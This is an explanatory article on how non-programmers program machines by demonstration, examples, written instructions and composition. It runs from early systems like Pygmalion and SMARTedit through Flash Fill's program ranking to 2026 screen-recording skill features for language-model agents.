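# How End Users Can Program AI Systems: Demonstrations, Instructions and Composition Languages

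## Showing, telling and composing: how people who do not code can program a machine

End users are people who use a computer system for their own work or life and are not professional programmers. End-user programming is any way in which they create or change automated behaviour. An accountant programs in this sense by writing a spreadsheet formula, a home owner by setting a heating schedule, and an office worker by creating a rule to sort incoming e-mail. The term now also covers recording a task on screen, or typing a paragraph of instructions, so that a language model carries out the task from then on.

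This section uses the word "program" broadly. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines a program as a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute or interpret. Adding up one column on a calculator is only a computation, but a formula is a program because it can also add up next month's column. By the same test, a video recorder set to tape a weekly show holds a program, and so does an AI system with a standing written instruction.

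Ko and colleagues define end-user programming by its purpose, as writing a program mainly for one's own use. This includes a professional developer who writes a quick script to track down a bug. An accountant counts when she tracks a family loan in a spreadsheet at home, but hardly when she maintains the tax spreadsheet her colleagues rely on. A definition by occupation would exclude professionals who write for themselves, but both definitions include a clerk or teacher who automates a chore. Defining it by purpose has the advantage of marking when a private tool gains other users and its untested parts start to matter.

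It is uncertain how many people do this. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, found that he had instead estimated the number of computer users in businesses, and they used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to make a new forecast for 2012. They expected 90 million computer users in American workplaces. Over 55 million of these would use spreadsheets or databases, and over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. The 55 million are only potential end-user programmers, since a person can use a spreadsheet without ever writing a formula. *End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters* therefore gives a range of 12 million to 50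 million. Even the low end is about four times the number of professional programmers, but all of these figures rest on a forecast more than twenty years old, and none of them covers people who instruct language models.

### Three routes to the same spreadsheet

Suppose a clerk receives invoices by e-mail. She copies the date, supplier and amount from each one into a spreadsheet, and asks a manager about any invoice above 1,000 euros. She wants a machine to take over this work, and she can program it in three ways.

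A person who cannot code can show the machine a task in two ways. In programming by demonstration, they perform the task once while software records their actions, and the system derives a reusable procedure from the recording. In programming by example, they supply only sample inputs with the outputs they want, such as three invoices and the three finished spreadsheet rows, and the system finds a program that fits them. Researchers do not use these names consistently. *A Survey of Demonstrational User Interfaces* (Aoki, 1999) traces "by example" to early systems that worked from input-output pairs and "by demonstration" to later ones in which users demonstrated operations, and adds that researchers had since come to use both terms for the same thing. For example, *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) is a thesis entirely about demonstration, and it summarizes the method as "Do What I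 Did".

She can also tell the machine what to do, in writing or aloud. Today she would usually be instructing an agent, a language model that chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or adding a row to a spreadsheet, and carries them out through software tools. She can save her instructions in a skill file, a text file that the agent loads when it is relevant to a task. The file is often named SKILL.md and is sometimes bundled with scripts.

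The third route is composing, or joining ready-made parts. The simplest form is a trigger-action rule, such as adding a row whenever an e-mail with an invoice arrives. For anything longer, the clerk needs a composition language, a textual or visual notation for joining AI components into one program. An AI component is a trained model, or a tool built on one, that does one job within a larger system. One component might read the amount off a scanned invoice, and an ordinary comparison with 1,000 would then determine whether the program sends the manager a message. The idea of joining parts is older than AI components. Ko and colleagues mention Yahoo Pipes, which let people combine and filter news feeds, and Apple's Automator, which chains operations across applications. Both limited users to a fixed set of operations.

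### Five steps, any of which can fail

Kosbie and Myers, in *PBD Invocation Techniques*, observed in 1993 that most demonstration systems share a common structure. A somewhat wider outline, with five steps, also fits instruction and composition. The user expresses an intent. The system interprets what the user did or wrote, then generalises from the recorded case to cases the user did not show. It shows the user the resulting program and then runs it. Any one of these steps can fail while the other four work, so a clerk who finds a wrong figure in her spreadsheet does not yet know which step to repair.

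Users fail to express what they want when they leave something out, usually without noticing. Halbert gives the example of deleting all the BASIC programs in a list of files. With typed commands, the user states the rule by writing a pattern that matches every file ending in ".BAS". In a system of windows and icons, the same user picks out the files by eye and deletes them one by one, so a recording shows which files were deleted but not the rule for choosing them. Sometimes users haven't yet decided what they want. One person who tried Halbert's system began recording before she had worked this out, and got stuck halfway.

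Interpretation turns raw input into meaningful operations. A recorder that stores cursor positions can replay them correctly only if every object stays in the same place on the screen, so Halbert recorded the commands behind the clicks ("move this document to that folder"). Written instructions also need interpretation. The "amount" of an invoice may be the sum before or after tax, and a system can choose the wrong one and apply it consistently.

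For generalisation there is an instructive experiment. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996), in *Instructible Agents*, report a study in which a researcher hidden behind a screen played the part of a learning agent called Turvy. Users taught Turvy to put a heading such as "[Agre 88]" above each entry in a bibliography. In the published dialogue, a composite of two sessions, the user types "88" for the first entry and Turvy takes the number for a constant, to be typed above every entry. Nothing in the demonstration ruled that out. Halbert's file list has the same difficulty, for if the user deletes A.BAS and A1.BAS and leaves LETTER.TXT alone, the rule could be "all BASIC files" or "all files beginning with A", and both fit what the user did. (The set of all programs in a given language that fit the examples so far is a version space.)

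The user caught the "88" because of the fourth step, in which Turvy announced the next action and waited for an OK before acting. She said no and pointed to the last two digits of the date. The full task had 18 entries, and doing it by hand would have taken more than 110 mouse clicks, 70 key presses and 90 menu commands. Four entries served as examples. Turvy made nearly all the edits on the other 14 and averaged four wrong predictions that users had to correct. Since a person was doing the generalising, these figures show that this kind of dialogue can work, but they are little evidence of what software of the time could do. Showing back fails when the display is hard to read or ambiguous. Several of Halbert's users struggled with the long chains of pictographs that showed where a piece of data came from, and one misread the word "any", which the program used to mean "every".

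Even if all of this goes correctly, a program can still fail when it runs because conditions have changed since the recording. Halbert's system looked up each document afresh by its description, and if two documents matched, it picked one arbitrarily. The course slides of Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group, warn that inferred macros "can be extremely brittle". The clerk's program may fail if a supplier changes the layout of its invoices.

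### From Pygmalion to screen recording

The idea has no single origin. Factory workers were already teaching industrial robots by moving their arms through a job, and Halbert describes a control box, built by Radia Perlman, that children as young as four used to record the movements of a small floor robot. The first general system was Pygmalion, which Smith (1975) presented as a creative programming environment. To define the factorial function, a user picked a number, such as 6, and worked out its factorial on the screen by dragging values between small pictures, which Smith called icons. The system recorded each step. When it reached a case it had no instructions for, such as the factorial of 1, it stopped and prompted the user for the missing piece. In a later commentary, Smith concedes that Pygmalion was for programmers, because the user had to insert a test for 1 while looking at a 6,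 and that kind of anticipation comes with experience.

Halbert applied the technique to office work in SmallStar, a simulation of the Xerox Star, an early office computer with documents and folders on a graphical desktop. While the user worked, SmallStar recorded the commands and attached to every object a "data description", a default guess at why the user had chosen it. The guess for a document might be its name, which the user could change on a form to, say, the first document in the folder. The user could add loops and conditions afterwards by editing the program. Halbert tried the system on five Xerox employees for one to two hours each. All five said they would use such a feature, and most grasped the main ideas with little instruction. However, the test conditions favored SmallStar. All five knew the Star well and had at least some acquaintance with programming, and Halbert did not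 compare SmallStar with Cusp, the Star's own programming language.

*Watch What I Do* (Cypher, Halbert and colleagues, 1993) collected 18 systems, together with a chronology and a suite of test tasks. One of them, Cypher's Eager, monitored a user's actions in HyperCard, an Apple program for building stacks of linked cards, without needing a record button. When it detected a repetition, it highlighted the item it predicted the user would click next. After a few correct predictions, the user could click an icon to have Eager finish the job. Office and web tools followed. Aoki describes DemoOffice, a 1996 system that joined e-mail to a database and built macros from the recorded history, which is close to what the invoice clerk needs. CoScripter recorded actions in the Firefox browser for replay and sharing, and Excel's Flash Fill brought programming by example to spreadsheet users.

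For most of this period researchers regarded telling as a weak method. Lieberman and Maulsby argued that giving explicit instructions is much like conventional programming, and that verbal specifications alone are full of ambiguity and too hard for users to compose. They wanted users to teach mainly by example, with spoken hints alongside. Language models have shifted the balance toward telling. Cypher, who had preferred demonstration throughout his career, now writes on his home page that these models have made his dream of end-user programming come true. But demonstration is still in use. In June and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released features that let a user record a task on screen for an agent to repeat.

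### The rule that a small invoice does not show

Suppose the clerk switches on such a recorder and processes an invoice for 340 euros. She opens the message, copies the date, the supplier and the amount, and saves the new row. She does not write to the manager, because 340 euros does not need approval. Her recording is identical to one made by a clerk in an office with no approval rule. A system may infer from general knowledge of offices that large payments often need approval, but the recording contains neither the rule nor the figure of 1,000.

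Halbert saw this as a difficulty in the method itself. A person working through an example follows only one branch of a condition. Recording both branches one after the other does not solve the problem, because the actions in the first may change things so that the second no longer makes sense, and the example satisfies only one side of the test. His own example is close to the clerk's. A mail-order office sends parcels under one pound by first-class mail and everything else by fourth-class. The user records the steps for a light parcel, selects the ones that belong to that case, wraps them in an "if", and enters the comparison, including the threshold, by hand (weight less than 1).

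If the clerk makes a second recording, processing an invoice for 1,400 euros and writing to the manager, the system has evidence that the procedure branches. It still cannot determine whether the limit is 500 or 1,000 euros, or whether the amount matters at all, since the second invoice may also come from a new supplier. When two demonstrations diverged, Tinker, a system that Henry Lieberman built for beginning Lisp programmers, prompted the user for a test to distinguish the cases.

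The clerk can state the rule in one sentence of plain language or as one comparison in a composition language. Both specify the threshold exactly, but the sentence leaves unclear whether the row should wait for the manager's answer, and the comparison is only as reliable as the component that reads the amount. Either way, the clerk has to think of the rule beforehand. Lieberman and Maulsby advised against asking that of users, because an agent is much easier to teach if users can deal with special cases as they arise. Their advice suits a bibliography, where the user watches each edit and can fix a mistake with one correction. With invoices, however, an agent taught this way would enter the first one above 1,000 euros in the spreadsheet without telling the manager, and the row would look like all the others.

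## Finding a program that fits a few examples

In the Turvy study a person behind a screen did the generalising. Software needs an explicit procedure for that step, and one well-developed procedure treats it as a search. A designer fixes a small language of possible programs, and the system looks for those that fit every example the user has given. If H is the set of all programs in the language and D the set of examples, each an input i with its output o, the version space is

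VS(H, D) = { h in H : h(i) = o for every example (i, o) in D }

A further example can remove programs from this set but never add one. The program the user gets therefore depends on the language as much as on the examples and, if several programs remain, on how the system picks one.

### Twelve programs from one edit

Suppose the clerk keeps a plain list of invoices, one per line, and wants to number them. Row 1 is "Acme 340". She types "#1" and a space just before the amount, which changes the line to "Acme #1 340". This edit consists of a place and a text. A small language might contain four descriptions of the place that fit what she did (after the fifth character, before the first digit, after the first space, or after "Acme" and its space) and three of the text (always "#1", the row number, or a running count of the invoices numbered so far). Any place can go with any text, so 4 × 3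 = 12 programs fit her example.

All twelve turn row 1 into "Acme #1 340". The table lists them by what each would make of row 2, "Nordia 95".

| Where to write | Always "#1" | "#" and the row number | "#" and a running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fifth character | Nordi#1 a 95 | Nordi#2 a 95 | Nordi#2 a 95 |
| Before the first digit | Nordia #1 95 | Nordia #2 95 (fits) | Nordia #2 95 (fits) |
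| After the first space | Nordia #1 95 | Nordia #2 95 (fits) | Nordia #2 95 (fits) |
| After "Acme" and its space | no such place | no such place | no such place |

The clerk also edits row 2 by hand, to "Nordia #2 95", which leaves four programs that fit her edits. Row 3 is blank, and row 4 reads "Baltic Paper 120". The four programs each give a different result for row 4: "Baltic Paper #4 120", "Baltic Paper #3 120", "Baltic #4 Paper 120" and "Baltic #3 Paper 120". She wants "Baltic Paper #3 120", with the running count of non-blank rows before the amount, but her edits so far don't favour it over the other three.

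If she had used the Baltic Paper line as her second example instead of Nordia, only the intended program would have remained. Two examples can leave four candidates or one, depending on which two the user chooses.

### Building large spaces from small ones

In *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2003) turned this bookkeeping into a general method and built SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits from demonstrations. SMARTedit ignores keystrokes and compares the editor's state (the text, cursor position, clipboard and selection) before and after each action. Overshooting with the cursor and coming back is therefore the same demonstration as going straight to the spot. Each step of a learned program is a function from one state to the next. Tom Mitchell's original version spaces held only classifications, such as whether an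 object belongs to a concept. Extending them to functions with any kind of output made them usable for programs.

The smallest building block is an atomic space, which the designer defines directly. In SMARTedit, one atomic space holds every function of the form f(x) = C, and another holds those of the form f(x) = x + C. After the cursor moves from row 5 to row 6, only f(x) = 6 ("go to row 6") remains in the first space and only f(x) = x + 1 ("go to the next row") remains in the second. An operation called a transform converts between integers and rows of text, so the designer can reuse both spaces for columns.

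A union collects alternative explanations of the same thing, such as "row 6" and "the next row". A join pairs explanations of different things, such as a row with a column or one action with the next. In the clerk's edit, the four possible places form one union and the three possible texts form another. The join of these unions contains the twelve programs.

When the system can check the parts separately, it can store the candidates for each part instead of every pair. With four places and three texts, it stores seven items instead of twelve and can rule out places and texts separately. Lau and colleagues call this an independent join. If a program has six steps and each step has ten possible explanations, the system stores 60 items to represent a million programs. Some steps do depend on each other, since a paste makes sense only after a cut or copy. If a designer treats them as independent,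 the system still stores fewer items but keeps some impossible programs.

With each new example, SMARTedit updates every atomic space by removing the functions that contradict the example. For text searches, it stores only the longest and shortest candidates instead of listing them all. A user who moves the cursor to the end of "PBD", for instance, may have been looking for "PBD", "BD", "D" or some longer string that ends there. The next example shortens the longest candidate to the ending that both places share, and if the cursor passed over an earlier "D", the shortest candidate can no longer be "D".

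Finally the system executes the whole space on a new case by a weighted vote. It runs every surviving program, groups the programs by their output, and adds up the weights in each group:

P(o) = sum of the weights of all programs f with f(i) = o

The designer sets the weights, and a join multiplies them. Suppose the designer gave "before the first digit" a weight of 0.6 and "after the first space" 0.4, and gave the row number 0.7 and the running count 0.3. For "Baltic Paper 120" in row 4, the highest-scoring output is "Baltic Paper #4 120" with 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while the line the clerk wants, "Baltic Paper #3 120", gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the supplier in row 4 had a one-word name, the two positions would be the same and their weights would add up, giving "#4" 70 percent and "#3" 30 percent. The 70 percent for the wrong answer would reflect what the designer expected users to want, not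 how often the system has been right.

SMARTedit shows the same effect on a real task, deleting the comments from a web page. After the user had deleted the first comment, the candidates for the cursor movement included "row 4 and column 21", "forward forty-two characters", "after the string *ample*" and "before the marker that opens a comment". For the second comment, SMARTedit first predicted a move to the end of the word "example", with a probability of 36 percent. It ranked this move first because Lau and colleagues had given the highest weight to search strings of exactly five characters, and "ample" has five while the comment marker has four. The user asked for another guess and got the correct move, which had a probability of 26 percent. By the third comment, that probability had risen to 93 percent.

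### How many examples SMARTedit needed

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, including numbering a list, reordering columns and converting bibliography entries. They trained it on the first repetition of a task, checked the learned program on the rest of the file, and added one repetition at a time until the program made no mistakes. Nine tasks needed one repetition, nine needed two, four needed three, and the other eight needed between four and nineteen. One task had seven repetitions and needed six of them as examples, so SMARTedit could automate only one.

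The task that needed nineteen examples was converting an array of numbers to a different format, with 117 repetitions in all. After two examples, the program was correct on the next sixteen items. The nineteenth item crossed a row boundary in the array, and two hypotheses that had agreed until then made different predictions. The wrong one had the greater weight. If that item had come earlier, three examples would have been enough. A user would have seen sixteen correct edits in a row from a program that was wrong, so a run of good results is weak evidence that a program is right when the items all look alike.

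The tests also gave SMARTedit some advantages. One of its authors performed all the demonstrations, and in a task with one loop inside another, the tester had to indicate when the inner loop should end. The researchers also knew the correct result for the whole file, which a user who needed the program would not know.

### Ten million programs from one name

Flash Fill, the Excel feature, has to infer more than SMARTedit because it gets only the finished cells, not the intermediate steps of an edit. Gulwani (2011) describes the prototype, an Excel add-in, in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. While studying help forums, he had noticed that people mostly explained their problems to the experts by giving examples, and that it took several rounds over several days to settle what they meant. He designed a language for the tasks he found there. Programs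 in this language build the output from constant strings and pieces copied from the input, possibly using loops or conditions. For instance, a program can turn "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ" into "3.6 OZ" by copying everything from just before the first number to the end.

Given a single example, the algorithm treats the gaps between the output's characters as points on a map. A link between two points holds every known way of producing the characters between them, and each route from the first point to the last is a program. Given several examples, the algorithm makes a map for each and keeps the routes that all the maps share. If they share none, it sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition on the input that distinguishes them.

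In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) count more than ten million programs that fit a single example, in which an Excel user turned "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". The "M" must be a constant, because "Roger" contains no "m". The "r" may be a constant, a copy of the last letter of "Roger", or the first letter in lower case. The last two interpretations would turn the next name in the column, "Simon", into "Mn. Simon" and "Ms. Simon".

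The system therefore has to rank the programs that fit the examples. Gulwani's first ranking followed Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right. It preferred programs with fewer pieces, copied text over constants, and positions defined by a pattern over positions counted in characters. He concedes that some of these choices are subjective. Singh and Gulwani show why simple rules like these are not enough, using two examples with single-letter pieces. In "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be a constant. In another user's list, "Mark Sipser" became "M.Sipser" and the next name was Louis Johnson, so the "M" should be copied from the first name.

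They therefore let software learn the ranking from about 175 tasks, each with five examples, taken from help forums and the Excel product team. Programs that fitted all five examples counted as correct, and those that fitted one but not all five counted as incorrect. The learning algorithm adjusted the weights of features, such as the length of a piece or how common a pattern is, so that at least one correct program would rank above all the incorrect ones. On tasks it had not trained on, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48. In one random split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking got 91 right from a single example, while the old ranking got none right. Even with five examples, the old ranking failed on 72 of these tasks, while the learned ranking failed on four.

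This is a large practical gain, and Singh and Gulwani credit it with making Flash Fill usable for millions of people. But the ranking is a guess about intent. A user in France might write "M.Sipser" because "M." stands for Monsieur, and want "M.Johnson" in the next row. Her example is the same as that of the user who wants initials, so both get the same program and one of them gets the wrong column. The learned ranking only makes it more likely that the program matches the more common intent.

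### What the guarantee covers

Gulwani proves that his algorithm is sound, meaning that if it succeeds, every program P it returns satisfies P(i) = o for each example (i, o) that the user gave. The proof does not cover other rows, so a program can still be wrong on every row the user did not fill in. He only conjectures that the algorithm will find a fitting program whenever the language contains one. This holds for programs without conditions but may fail in general, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that the language contains no fitting program.

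Learning theory offers a stronger promise at a much higher price. Lau and colleagues cite a bound on the number of examples m:

m > (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, drawn at random from the inputs the program will be run on, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every program fitting them all is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For an error rate of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, the bound requires 55 examples for a language of only twelve programs and 192 for a language of ten million. Users in the SMARTedit study did not want to give more than one or two. The bound covers the worst case, and most of the 30 editing tasks needed far fewer examples. But that success depends on the language and weights happening to suit the task, which the examples alone cannot show.

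A spreadsheet makes things easier because it has a limited number of rows, and the system does not have to decide between programs that give the same results on all of them. In one of Gulwani's forum cases, the expert's program looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. A program that required digits might well have given the same results on every row the user had. The add-in takes all the programs that fit the user's examples, runs them on every row and highlights the cells where their results differ. Programs that agree on the current rows can still disagree when the user adds new ones.

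### Mistakes, missing words and missing reasons

A single slip can empty the version space. If the clerk types "#3" next to Nordia, none of the three texts in her language fits, so all twelve programs are ruled out. Lau and colleagues assume that examples contain no errors, so a SMARTedit user who accidentally accepted a wrong prediction could lose the whole space and have to start again. They suggest giving contradicted programs a very small weight instead of zero, but had not built this.

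Gulwani's add-in can catch some errors in a user's examples. One user who was shortening names wrote "Otis, D." and "Mary, L." but misspelled Kimberly Jones as "Kimberley, J.". No single program produced all three, and no condition in the language separated Kimberly's row from the other two, so the algorithm set her row aside, learned from the rest, and suggested "Kimberly, J." instead. This works only if the faulty row looks like the others. If Kimberly's full name had contained a hyphen, the algorithm could have used the hyphen as a condition and made the misspelling part of the program.

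The language may also be unable to express the intended program. SMARTedit's language had no conditions. Flash Fill's has them, but in the 2011 version they can only check whether a text contains some pattern a given number of times, and cannot compare two numbers. Suppose the clerk adds a column for the manager's approval and writes "no" next to 340 and "yes" next to 1,400. The language cannot express her rule, "above 1,000", but it can express another rule that fits both examples, which is to write "yes" if the amount contains a comma. This rule gives the right answer for 2,600 and 95, but the wrong one for exactly 1,000 and for any larger amount typed without the comma. If the search found no program, the clerk would know that something was wrong. Here it finds one that fills most of the column correctly, so she may not notice the errors.

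A larger language would include the comparison, but also many more programs that fit the examples by accident. One of these programs could fit any set of examples by treating each as a special case, but it would not generalise to new inputs. Gulwani guards against this by keeping the number of groups as small as possible.

A wider choice of programs doesn't help if the reason for an action never appeared on the screen, as when the clerk did not write to the manager about an invoice for 340 euros. In *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, a chapter of a 2001 book on programming by example, Richard McDaniel argues that demonstrated behaviour always depends on variables in the user's head, which users often don't notice or assume are obvious. Systems that watch in the background, as Eager did, have no good way to ask about these variables. According to McDaniel, such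 systems can handle behaviours with at most one of them.

McDaniel's answer is to let the user give hints, and he built several kinds into Gamut, a system for making video games by demonstration. The user can place objects in a margin outside the visible game to hold information such as whose turn it is. She can draw an arrow from a spaceship to show its speed and direction, which aren't visible in the picture of the ship. While demonstrating a move, she moves the ship and arrow together to the arrow's tip and highlights the arrow's old position, so that Gamut looks for a rule connecting the move to that position. Ready-made parts such as timers supply behaviour that would be tedious to demonstrate. Another system, Cima, also accepted negative hints, which mark something as irrelevant.

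By the same method, the clerk could type the approval limit into its own cell and highlight it whenever she writes to the manager. If the language can compare numbers, the search could then use both the amount and the limit. But, as with a written rule, she has to think of the limit first, and McDaniel accepts this. He thinks the user of such a system is still a programmer who does the hard conceptual work, and that a system cannot learn a behaviour its user does not understand. Hints therefore help a user who knows her rule but has no way to show it, and do little for one who follows a rule out of habit. The variables that people overlook often belong to such habitual rules.

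### Examples that people choose

All of these methods assume that users supply examples good enough to learn from. *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 39 participants, 14 of whom had no background in computer science. The participants read descriptions of six operations on lists of numbers and wrote up to ten examples for each, without feedback. The researchers then trained five program synthesis systems on each person's examples: three based on logic programming (Popper, Metagol and Aleph), one Bayesian system designed to model human learning, and the 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a language model for code. They tested the learned programs on 2,000 new cases, where the default score was 50 percent, and counted only the best of the five systems each time.

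For comparison, a program synthesis researcher who knew the five systems also wrote a set of examples. With that set, at least one system reached 100 percent on every operation. The participants' averages were as follows.

| Operation | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Last element of a list | 89% | 93% |
| Length of a list | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
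| Largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Drop the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Is the list in ascending order? | 85% | 74% |

Hocquette and colleagues conclude that people typically do not provide sufficient examples, which fits some rows of the table better than others. Most sets of examples produced a program with either 100 or 50 percent accuracy, so the average of 89 percent for "last element" means that a clear majority of people taught it successfully. The ascending-order test supports the conclusion most strongly. None of the 14 participants without a computer science background got a fully accurate program, and only three of the 25 others did. A computer science background made no significant difference on any of the six operations.

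Randomly generated examples did better than human ones in some comparisons. With only their first two examples, both groups scored significantly below random lists of up to 100 elements. With all ten, only the computer science group scored significantly below random lists, and only when those lists were about as long as the participants' own.

Some participants made mistakes or misread the task, for instance by keeping the first k elements when they should have dropped them. Removing the faulty examples improved the results but did not make them perfect. Another problem was that participants wrote short lists of small numbers, which fit many rules by coincidence. To teach ascending order, one participant gave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as sorted lists, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 as unsorted ones. A system learned that a list is sorted if its second element is at least as large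 as its first. Another participant tried to teach "last element" with two lists of four numbers, and a system learned "fourth element".

The specialist taught "last element" with a single list of six numbers. "Sixth element" also fits that list, but its program is longer, and the system chose the shorter one. The specialist's examples worked partly because they suited the way these systems rank programs, which ordinary users have no reason to know. The participants were not told that the examples were for a program synthesis system. Unlike Flash Fill users, they also could not see a wrong result and add an example to correct it.

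A person shown those four lists would probably say "sorted" at once, because people share a sense of which rules are worth teaching. None of the five systems in the study, including a language model that might have been expected to share some of that sense, learned an accurate ascending-order test from any of the 14 participants without a computer science background. Larger models may well rank the intended rule higher, but "sorted" and "the second element is at least as large as the first" give the same answers on the participant's four lists.

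## Recording a task for a language-model agent

In SMARTedit and Flash Fill, a designer decides in advance which programs the system can find. A language model doesn't need a predefined set of programs. It reads a recording of a task and describes the steps and their purpose in ordinary language. An agent later uses this description to do the task again, choosing its own actions based on what is on the screen at the time.

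OpenAI and Anthropic brought this method to office workers in the summer of 2026. OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June for Codex, its agent for coding and office work. Anthropic released Record a skill on 21 July in Cowork, the workspace section of its Claude desktop app. Both features turn a recording into a skill file.

### A description instead of a replay

A simple macro stores mouse clicks and key presses and plays them back. Suppose the clerk records one while she copies an invoice from her mailbox. If a new message later pushes the invoice down a line, the macro copies from the wrong message. SmallStar's data descriptions avoided this problem, but the user could choose only from the kinds that Halbert had built in. The same step in a skill file might read "open the newest unread message with an invoice attached and find the total due". An agent can follow that instruction even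 if the message has moved, and probably also if a supplier writes "balance" instead of "total".

The agent does not have to repeat the recorded clicks. According to OpenAI's guide, *Record & Replay*, Codex treats the skill as context and completes the task with whatever tools it has, including Computer Use (operating the Mac's screen directly), browser actions, and plugins that connect Codex to other software. For example, if a clerk demonstrates the job by copying from a mail window, Codex may read the message through a mail plugin instead.

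This flexibility comes without a guarantee like Gulwani's soundness proof, and a description drafted by a language model can leave out a step or get a purpose wrong and still read well. Neither company's guide describes testing the draft against the recording. The user also gets only one interpretation, without the highlighting that Gulwani's add-in used to mark doubtful cells. Because the agent interprets the text afresh on each run, the same skill may lead to different actions from one run to the next.

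### From recording to saved skill

To record a task in Codex, the user opens the Plugins page, selects "Record a skill", and gets a suggested prompt that she can edit before sending. OpenAI advises her to state her goal here and say which inputs will vary. Codex then asks for permission to record, and she performs the task until she stops the recording. Codex uses the captured actions and window content to draft a skill that covers when to use the procedure, which inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. She can ask for changes to the draft. To reuse the skill, she starts a new conversation, asks Codex to apply it, and supplies any inputs that have changed, such as a file or a date range.

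Anthropic's version captures more of what the user does and lets her explain it as she goes. *How to create custom skills* lists screen video, clicks, typing and voice as the inputs. A bar on the screen shows the number of steps so far. After about ten minutes the recording stops automatically, and the app sends Claude everything recorded by then, as if the user had clicked "Done". A long task can therefore produce a draft based on only its first part.

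Claude's proposed skill then appears on a card, where the user can save or dismiss it. She has to expand the card to read the skill, so she can save it without reading it. If the recording overlaps with a skill she already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead of a new one. The clerk can therefore add a second case later, much as a second example narrowed the version space in SMARTedit. But here a language model combines the two cases, and nothing guarantees that the revised text still fits the first.

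Anthropic keeps screenshots of the session with the task, but not the video or audio. The screenshots don't capture what the user said, so it is best for her to check right away that the text includes the rules she spoke.

| | Record & Replay (OpenAI) | Record a skill (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Actions and window content | Screen video, clicks, typing, and voice if the microphone is on |
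| When the user explains | In a typed prompt beforehand, and in later refinements | Aloud while recording, and in later edits |
| Length | Until the user stops | About 10 minutes |
| Computer | Mac only | Mac only |
| Excluded | European Economic Area, United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch | Free and Enterprise plans |

Both makers limited availability at launch. OpenAI's recorder also requires Computer Use to be on, and an organisation that manages Codex centrally can turn both features off with one setting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes (2026) announced the recorder for eligible Business users on 18 June, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* contain a similar entry for companies and universities. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* reported that by late August the recorder also worked in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's setting for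 office tasks.

Little seems to have changed since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list no change to Record & Replay between 9 September and 26 October. In that period OpenAI brought Appshots, a tool for sharing a single window with ChatGPT, to Windows, but the notes don't list a Windows version of the recorder. They may not show changes for individual subscribers. In mid-August, Anthropic's help page still limited its recorder to the Mac and to the Pro, Max and Team plans.

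### Where the 1,000-euro rule comes in

Suppose the clerk records herself entering the invoice for 340 euros without explaining what she is doing. A good draft would have the agent open the message, find the date, supplier and amount, add them to the next empty row, and check that the row matches the invoice. It would take the invoice as its input. This is more than a macro could extract, because the model can recognise a date in any supplier's layout. But the recording gives the model no basis for the approval rule, and a threshold the model invented would look just like one the clerk had demonstrated.

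With the microphone on, she can say while saving the row, "This one is under 1,000 euros, so I just enter it. Above 1,000 I ask my manager first." Anthropic recommends narrating such reasons, for example why one skips a step or how one chooses between two options. In Codex she can type the same rule into the opening prompt or add it to the draft. OpenAI tells users to refine the skill with hidden preferences such as naming conventions, default values and "decision points".

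In both products, the user states the rule in words, while the demonstration shows the spreadsheet's layout and the order of the work. Vaughan (2026) supports the same division in *Record and Replay*, a post on his blog about Codex. He argues that a recording captures one path through a task, and that a condition of the form "if X then Y, else Z" is clearer in text. Lieberman and Maulsby wanted a similar combination of instruction and demonstration in 1996.

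Narration helps only if the user says something that the screen does not show. In the discussion below *Introducing Record & Replay*, the launch post on OpenAI's forum, one user remarked that people's commentary often amounts to "I click here, then there", which is hard for both an AI and a human to learn from. The clerk is especially likely to leave out the approval rule while entering a small invoice, because the rule requires no action from her there. She would do better to record the invoice for 1,400 euros, because the recording then includes the visible step of writing to the manager, and she can naturally explain at that point why she is doing it and what happens below the limit.

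Her sentence still leaves some cases undecided, such as an invoice for exactly 1,000 euros. She can find these cases when she reads the draft, but only if she thinks of them.

As another safeguard, Tom's Guide suggests building a pause into the skill. Its sample prompt for calendar invitations has ChatGPT ask the user to check the guests, date and time before sending, in case two contacts have the same name. The clerk could ask to see each row before the agent saves it. This would let her catch a large invoice that had slipped past the rule, but she would have to look at every small one too. The pause is itself a written instruction, so it works only if the agent follows it.

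### When the agent knows the steps but cannot do them

An agent can have a correct description of a task and still be unable to carry it out. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, tried to teach Claude to upload a large video file from a Mac to YouTube through Safari. Claude learned the steps, but the saved skill could not complete the upload. Safari did not support the browser actions Claude needed, and the alternative route through Chrome could not handle a file that large. The newsletter now advises readers to record the task first and then let Claude help choose a method it can run.

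This kind of failure rarely happens with a macro, which uses the same mouse and keyboard input as the person who recorded it. An agent may not have the same tools as the person demonstrating the task. The clerk could record a flawless demonstration in an accounting program that the agent cannot operate, and narrating it would not help. She would find out only by running the skill. Tom's Guide recommends keeping the first few runs small when a skill moves files, because a misplaced file is harder to fix than a wrong entry in a form.

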